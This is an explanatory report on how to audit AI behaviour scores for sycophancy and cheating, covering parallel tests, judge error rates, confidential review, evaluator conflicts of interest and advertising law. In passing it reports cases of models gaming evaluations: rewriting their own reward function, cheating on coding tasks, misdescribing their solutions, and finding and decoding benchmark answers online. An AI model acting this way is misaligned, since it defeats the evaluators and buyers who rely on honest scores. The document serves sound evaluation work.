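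The raters judged both studies of reward hacking to be weak evidence for it. In one, researchers trained models on tasks that became increasingly easy to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. They did this less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The raters marked the study down because its training conditions were artificial and may never arise in ordinary development.

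Choosing between "caution" and "insufficient" is a matter of judgement, and for one property that choice determined the result. Uuk and colleagues found weak evidence against situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. Stricter ratings would have made that evidence strong, and more generous ones could have turned it into weak evidence in favour. The raters could also see a language model's list of possible problems with each study, so their ratings were not completely independent. Because no outside standard exists for checking the rules that combine the ratings, the team published the rules in full so that others can vary them. An auditor of a behaviour score should do the same.

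Uuk and colleagues' rubric needs a rating for missing information before anyone uses it on a secret score. They excluded studies that gave too few details for a rigorous assessment, but missing details are the main difficulty with a secret score. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations' *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025) includes such a rating. On its scale from 0 to 4, 1 means "inadequate" and 0 means that the publisher gave too little information to rate. Either rating, on a quality that is critical to using the test safely, puts the test below the minimum standard for its purpose. Reviewers should then recommend it only for research, or for highly skilled experts in exceptional circumstances.

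A scorer that publishes no evidence gets a 0, the same as one that publishes bad evidence, because a buyer cannot rely on evidence that no outsider has seen. This may look unfair to a scorer with good private data, whose behaviour score may still be accurate.

### Rebuilding the test

An auditor who can query the scored models can build a parallel test by writing new items from the scorer's published definition, fixing the judge's instructions in advance, copying whatever settings the scorer has disclosed, and running the same models. For cheating on programming tasks, some of this work has already been done. Gabor and colleagues took their problems from a public collection and detected cheating with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files.

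The two rankings will not match perfectly even if both tests are good. If their reliabilities are 0.68 and 0.60, for example, the highest correlation to expect is 0.64. If the auditor tests 20 models and finds a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. A parallel test with 20 models can therefore detect a badly wrong ranking, but it is too imprecise to confirm the details of a good one.

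This correlation, like reliability, is higher when the models differ widely, so the auditor should also report the correlation among the leading models alone.

When two tests disagree, it can be hard to tell whether either is wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, because Gray Swan's interval for Opus is wide. The two tests may also present different kinds of temptation to cheat. peralice suspects that Fable overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus does, and that the two models differ mainly in how they respond to a particular, recognisable kind of opportunity to cheat. If so, both results could be accurate for what each test measures.

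*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found that small changes in wording can also affect the results, so an auditor should write several versions of each item and measure how much the ranking changes between versions. If the scorer's ranking differs from the auditor's by no more than that, the parallel test gives no reason to doubt the scorer's ranking.

An auditor can use old items that the scorer has released to help explain a disagreement. The auditor runs them on a model whose results on those items the scorer has published. If the rates match, the auditor's software and judge probably work like the scorer's, so the disagreement probably comes mostly from the new items. If the rates don't match, the auditor should check the settings first, then whether the developer has updated the model since the scorer tested it.

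### Sending responses to the judge

Some scorers may be willing to score responses that an auditor submits, which lets the auditor test the judge directly without seeing its instructions. The scorer's management has to agree to this, but the staff who run the judge should not know which submissions belong to the audit, since they might handle those more carefully.

To test whether a model's name affects the judge's labels, the auditor submits the same 500 responses three times in different orders, twice under one model name and once under another. The two submissions under the same name show how much the labels vary by chance. If 10 labels differ between those two but 45 differ when the name changes, the name is affecting the judge's labels. The scorer could fix this by hiding names from the judge.

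If the scorer runs the models itself, the auditor can enter one model under two names and compare the scores, which will differ somewhat by chance. If the model cheats in about 4% of runs and each score comes from 1,000 independent runs on the same scenarios, the two scores should usually be within 1.7 percentage points of each other. A larger gap suggests that the scorer treats the two entries differently, perhaps by repeating failed runs for one of them.

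The auditor collects responses with known labels, some that clearly show the behaviour and some that clearly don't. At least two people agree on each label. The responses should come from real models and include near misses, such as warm praise for an essay that deserves it. For cheating, the auditor can use runs in which a program has recorded whether the agent edited its test files.

Suppose the auditor submits 200 responses without flattery to a sycophancy scorer, and the judge marks 10 of them as flattering. The false positive rate is 10/200 = 5%. For a proportion *p* out of *n* responses, the Wilson interval is

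(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. The simpler formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 2.0% to 8.0%, which is too low at both ends because it treats the variation in small proportions as symmetric.

This uncertainty matters a great deal for a model with a low score. Suppose a model scores 8% for sycophancy, and the judge catches 90% of real flattery and has a false positive rate of 5%. The usual correction for judge errors then gives a true rate of 3.5%. At the lower end of the interval for the false positive rate, the true rate would be about 6%, and at the upper end false alarms could account for the whole score. Estimating a false positive rate of 5% to within 1 point would take about 1,800 known negatives.

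The auditor should compare the measured false-alarm rate with the published scores. If the measured rate is 5% but one model on the same leaderboard scores only 1%, the judge cannot be wrongly flagging 5% of that model's responses. Either the auditor's known negatives are harder to judge than ordinary responses, or the judge wrongly flags some models' responses more often than others'. Submitting known negatives from each model would show which explanation is right.

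To test whether style affects the score, the auditor rewrites responses to make them longer or friendlier without changing the behaviour, then submits both versions. Suppose 100 honest but blunt reviews of essays each get a longer, warmer version. The judge flags 4 of the blunt versions as flattering and 14 of the warm ones. Two reviews are flagged in both versions, so 12 are flagged only in the warm version and 2 only in the blunt one. If style made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

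People who don't know the judge's verdicts have to confirm that the behaviour stayed the same, because a warmer tone can itself become flattery, and a change in the verdict would then be correct.

A developer could use this kind of access to train a model to satisfy the judge, so the scorer should offer it only to auditors and limit the number of submissions. These tests also don't show whether the items are suitable, since a judge could label every response correctly even if the questions were the wrong ones.

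### Reading the items and logs

An auditor with confidential access can check the test's content by having two reviewers independently read a random sample of items and decide whether each one fits the published definition. If they read 60 and find no misfits, the share of misfits in the whole set is probably below 5%. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a scorer who chose the items could pick the ones that fit best.

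The auditor then recalculates the score from the saved responses and counts any runs the scorer left out. Dropping crashed runs may be reasonable, but it lowers the score if agents tend to crash the software while trying to cheat. Comparing the number of logged runs with the model providers' bills is a simple way to find missing runs.

The auditor should also relabel a random sample of responses, reading each one closely, because skimming can make a correct grader look faulty. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the grader seemed to have a bug that was producing false alarms. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because Fable had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, enough to change what the solutions did.

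Partial access may not be enough. The teachers' expert in Houston failed despite having it, and reported that the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions were still missing. For a behaviour score, the equivalents are the exact version of the judge and its instructions, the software and settings for each model, the rules for dropping runs, and the formula that combines the results. The auditor should first use these to reproduce at least one published score from the logs.

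Confidential review has a long history in psychological testing. EFPA tells reviewers to sign a non-disclosure agreement when a publisher has important material that it won't make public, such as how a scoring algorithm was developed. The reviewers must then state in the published review that their rating depends on material that test users cannot see. EFPA considers it critical that these reviewers do not compete with the publisher. If the material is unpublished but not confidential, and contains valuable information, reviewers should recommend releasing it.

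EFPA's criteria build partly on those of COTAN, the Dutch committee on tests and testing. In Britain, publishers voluntarily submit tests to the British Psychological Society (BPS), where two reviewers and two editors assess each test against the EFPA model. In the United States, the Buros Center for Testing publishes critical reviews in its *Mental Measurements Yearbook*. The center's *Reviewer Information* requires reviewers to keep all test items confidential, and its *Reviewers Guide for the Mental Measurements Yearbook Series* allows them to use AI only for help with editing.

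Test review systems can miss the worst tests. Buros reviews a test only if the publisher has documented at least minimal technical data, such as reliability estimates and validity evidence, according to the Buros Center for Testing's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each Buros yearbook covers only about 200 new or revised tests, and publishers must submit them, according to a Carlow University library guide. A publisher with poor evidence can therefore avoid review by not submitting its test. A register of behaviour scores would be more useful if it also listed the scorers who had declined a review.

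### Secret or public items

The main argument for secrecy is contamination, and models can also look up public items during a test. MIRI cites an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Publishing items can carry other risks, since people who want a weapon could use a prompt that gets a model to help with one.

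However, outsiders found several of the flaws described in earlier sections by reading public material. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and showed that many "harmful" ones broke no policy, and Gupta and colleagues found the fault in SycEval's template the same way. If the prompts and template had been secret, the scores would probably still look sound. Secrecy also prevents a developer from contesting a particular result, and the Houston teachers made the same complaint about their own scores.

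Contamination is a good reason to hide the test items but a poor reason to hide everything else. A scorer can publish the definition, the number of items of each kind, the formula, the judge's error rates and the results for each scenario without revealing any item. Publishing the judge's instructions is riskier, because a developer could train a model to avoid whatever they mention. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that ranks models by how much it costs to defeat their safeguards, published a full technical report but withheld some attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

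A sensible compromise is to publish old items and let reviewers read the current ones in confidence. A scorer with 500 items could retire 100 at random in each round and release them with the models' responses and the judge's labels. If outsiders find that 10 of the 100 don't fit the definition, the share of misfits in the full set is probably between about 6% and 17%. Anyone can do this check without a confidentiality agreement. Items written since the last round may be better or worse, so confidential reviewers should concentrate on those.

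A scorer can share material with an official body without submitting to an audit. NIST reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive data from a Gray Swan competition, including participants' attack strategies. But the center also helped to design the analysis, so in an audit it would be checking some of its own work. For a confidential review to reassure people who can't see the items, the reviewers should have had no part in making the score, and the scorer should have no power to stop them from publishing their conclusions.

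## Reporting the evidence and limiting the claims

A scorer can publish most of what a reader needs to judge a score while keeping its test items secret, but few do. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in its collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and developers none.

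### What to publish with a score

Suppose a scorer tests ten models on 400 short English conversations in which university students ask for feedback, facts or advice. Model A scores 6.0% for sycophancy, model B scores 6.5%, and the other eight score at least 13%. The scorer could publish the following record alongside these results.

| What to publish | Entry for this invented score |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Comparing models that university students will use in English |
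| Uses not supported | Other languages, long conversations, younger pupils, and claims about honesty or safety in general |
| Definition | Treating a student's work, views or conduct more favourably than if the student had shown no preference |
| Item sampling | 400 items written from a domain map, 50 control items with excellent essays, and a list of what the map leaves out |
| Judge error by model | For model A, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, with intervals, and the same figures for the other nine |
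| Reliability | Paired intervals for the gaps between models. For A and B, the gap is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.8 |
| External evidence | A correlation of 0.6 with another sycophancy test across the ten models (interval −0.05 to 0.89), and no data from real conversations |
| Version history | Exact models, settings and test dates, and a note that the judge has changed since last year |
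| Funding | All funders, any sales to the developers of the ten models, and staff ties to them |

The record fits on a page. Scorers will be most tempted to leave out the entries on unsupported uses and external evidence, because these show the scores' weaknesses. For example, a correlation across ten models with an interval that includes zero is weak support, and a buyer should be able to see that without asking.

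Most people will see only the number, so the scorer should attach a short label to it in every chart and data file. For model A, the label might be "6.0% on short English chats with university students, September 2026, not checked against real use".

### Rewriting three headlines

Suppose that the scorer's press office drafts three headlines from these results.

The claim "Model A is the least sycophantic AI" goes further than the evidence. The interval for the gap between A and B includes zero, so B could easily be the less sycophantic of the two, and the scorer tested only ten models in one kind of conversation. The evidence supports the narrower claim "Models A and B score lowest of the ten models tested for flattering students in short English chats".

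The second is "Model A's flattery halves in a year". The scorer published 12% for the previous version of model A, then switched to a new judge. When the new judge relabelled the saved responses, the previous version scored 8%, so the change of judge accounts for two-thirds of the apparent fall from 12% to 6%. The 95% interval for the remaining 2 points runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.8. The evidence would support the headline "Model A scores 6% for flattery, with no clear change since last year".

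The third is "Universities can trust model A's feedback". Model A overpraised only 4 of 100 weak essays, but it also praised only 27 of the 50 excellent essays among the control items, while B praised 44. Part of model A's low score may therefore come from a general tendency to withhold praise, and the scorer never checked whether its feedback was accurate. A more useful claim for a university would be "Model A rarely overpraised weak essays in a test, but withheld praise from almost half the excellent ones".

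"Model A scores 6%" is better wording than "Model A flatters 6% of students". The second wording would be wrong even if the students in the test were typical, because the 6% is a share of test items, not of students, and it includes the judge's false alarms. With the error rates in the table, the corrected rate is about 4.5%.

A caveat in the body of a press release does not correct an overstated headline, because people share headlines without the text below them. The scorer should have someone who did not write the headline compare it with the record. This reviewer can follow Salaudeen and colleagues' procedure for matching claims to evidence.

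### What existing templates require

Scorers can base their record on the framework in *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on 730 recommendations from a review of 52 papers. The framework covers a test's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication, as well as validity, contamination and the constructs tested. The accompanying website fills in much of the record automatically from existing databases. It traces each result to a particular benchmark, subset and metric, so readers can see which results make up a combined score.

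All the fields are optional. The researchers made them so because people have rarely kept up with forms they must fill in by hand, and because a partly completed card still allows some comparison. This is a reasonable way to get a template adopted, but it protects buyers poorly because they may not notice a blank field. The website covers only what scorers are likely to publish, and leaves decisions such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing to linked documents. It helpfully labels a result as coming from a developer, a third party or a collaboration, but does not show who paid for it.

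Chehbouni and colleagues designed LLJ Cards for tests that use a language model as a judge. Their 45 questions cover the judge's exact version and instructions, what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, what harm a wrong result could do, who is funding the judge's use, and when the scorer plans to retire the system.

The cards have two gaps that matter for behaviour scores. Their questions on evaluating the judge invite "non-aggregated results" but do not specifically require error rates for each model being compared. A scorer can also complete the validity part of the card by truthfully answering "no" to "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?" Because the cards concern the judge, a scorer needs another way to document how it ran the tested models and whether the score predicts behaviour in real use.

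In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and applies only to automated benchmarks, so it leaves out tests by human attackers and studies of real use. The United States also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network's July 2026 best-practice document is aimed more directly at third-party evaluators.

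A scorer could use Evaluation Cards for the test, LLJ Cards for the judge, and the record above as a summary. Whichever templates it uses, it should write "not tested" where evidence is missing, because a blank could also mean that the scorer forgot the question, considered it irrelevant or withheld an unfavourable answer.

### Conflicts of interest

The record includes a funding entry because money can affect a score even if everyone marks honestly. Suppose a scorer also sells attack testing to developers. A client that trains its next model on the attacks it bought may do better on the scorer's public test, because the same staff wrote both in the same style. This would be a form of contamination, and readers would have no reason to suspect it unless they knew about the sale.

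The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that evaluate AI, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence in AEF-1, its standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. The nonprofit Transluce, a member that founded and chairs the forum, dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025 on its *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

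The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The letter rules out evaluators that a leading AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept payment that depends on their findings. The second condition would exclude the attack-testing firm above from embedded work for its clients, but the firm could still rank them on public leaderboards, which the letter does not cover.

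*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members are themselves too close to the industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a conflict. The post describes connections but does not show that any of them changed a finding. Its argument is about whether the public can trust the arrangement, which depends on the appearance of influence as well as actual influence.

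People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That led to a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which looks for loopholes in the standard's wording. For example, the checklist question on employment covers only evaluation staff who also work for the provider or its direct competitors while evaluating. It does not cover someone who left the company last month, recently finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

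Bak-Coleman gives a recent example from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. METR disclosed the talks in the assessment's disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such talks. But a checklist is supposed to catch what a less careful evaluator would omit, and a question about simultaneous employment would miss job talks.

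The rule on control has a similar gap, because it mentions only the company whose system is being evaluated. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations offer a possible model for handling such ties. Members of their guideline panels who have a relationship with a competing drug or device company can join the discussion, but can't vote on the recommendations that the relationship affects.

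Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies, and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Extra questions could fix the first two problems. The last is harder to fix, because any evaluator who needs a developer's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Scorers who test models through the ordinary public service have less reason to do so, which is one advantage of shallow access.

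### Who should pay

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things. They should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI, so whether it would meet these independence conditions depends partly on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

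Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that charitable funding avoids direct payment by developers but is unpredictable. It proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. Pooling would weaken the link between a company's payment and its results. Evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so people outside it would need to decide who receives the money. A scorer funded this way should state in its record who made that decision.

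### Who controls the report

A developer can influence a third-party report by paying for it or by having the right to edit it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). However, Anthropic can require METR to redact information in predefined sensitive categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

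In an early use of these powers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential material to speed up their own work. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

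METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing because readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still can't check them. If a scorer published a deception score on the same terms, a buyer could reasonably use it as expert opinion, but not as a measurement backed by public evidence.

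OpenAI's terms are similar. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. For a behaviour score, a delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a finding published three months after a release comes too late for the first buyers.

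In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends largely on who settles disputes over redactions. If an outside arbitrator decided whether material fell within the agreed categories, the developer could protect its secrets without judging its own redactions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

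### Corrections and contracts

A corrections policy is the easiest way to hold a scorer to its claims. It should specify where to report an error, how soon the scorer will reply, and what size of error leads to a correction. A sensible rule is to correct any error in the record, and to alert known users if the error changes a grade, reverses a stated comparison or removes support for a headline. The scorer should correct the headline as well as the data page. Developers can have a week to check facts before publication, provided that they all get the same week and none gets a veto.

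Scorers can also set conditions when they license their data or logo. For example, a scorer might let a developer advertise its score only with the short label, and require it to stop once it replaces the tested model.

Buyers have more power, because they can withhold money. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* discusses M-26-04, a US Office of Management and Budget memo that requires federal agencies to ensure that the models they use are accurate, truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forum AI argues that if agencies accept vendors' own evaluations as proof, they move the problem of self-certification without solving it. The argument is sound, although Forum AI evaluates models for political bias and so stands to gain if agencies agree.

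Outside evidence is not enough if it concerns a different use. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why the evaluations are valid evidence, before anyone deploys their AI systems in a critical field such as healthcare. A buyer can make the same demand in a tender. The buyer can also require notice when the vendor changes the model, and reserve the right to test the model on the buyer's own conversations.

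A contract's cancellation threshold needs to allow for chance. Suppose a university will accept sycophancy in up to 10% of conversations and labels a random sample of 400. If it could cancel whenever the sample rate exceeded 10%, a vendor whose true rate was exactly 10% would lose the contract almost half the time. If it could cancel only when the whole 95% interval lay above 10%, which would take at least 52 sycophantic conversations, that vendor would lose the contract about 3% of the time.

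### Advertising law

US law already penalises some unsupported claims about AI. The nearest precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that its model had been trained to classify academic writing effectively but not the wider range of text that Workado described.

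In validity theory, this was a failed extrapolation from one kind of text to others. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. The case ended in a settlement, so the order binds only Workado, and no court ruled on how much evidence an accuracy claim needs.

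A developer that advertised "the least sycophantic AI" based on the invented score above would be taking a similar risk. It could not safely blame the scorer, because advertisers must have evidence for their own claims. A company that sells behaviour scores could also face legal action if it advertised an accuracy it had never measured.

An older case deals more directly with paid rankings. In 2020 the commission settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. It alleged that LendEDU had called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to the companies it ranked. Since October 2024, a commission rule has also forbidden businesses to present review organisations they control as independent sources of opinions on products like their own. This general rule would cover an AI developer that secretly ran a leaderboard, but not one that was only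 a leaderboard's client.

Enforcement also depends on the commission's priorities. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. That case did not concern a false accuracy claim, so the reasoning in Workado still applies.

The commission generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits, which include many of the groups that publish behaviour scores. It can act against a company that misuses a nonprofit's score in an advertisement, but usually not against the nonprofit for overstating the score. The main checks on these nonprofits are their own corrections policies and buyers who ask to see the record.
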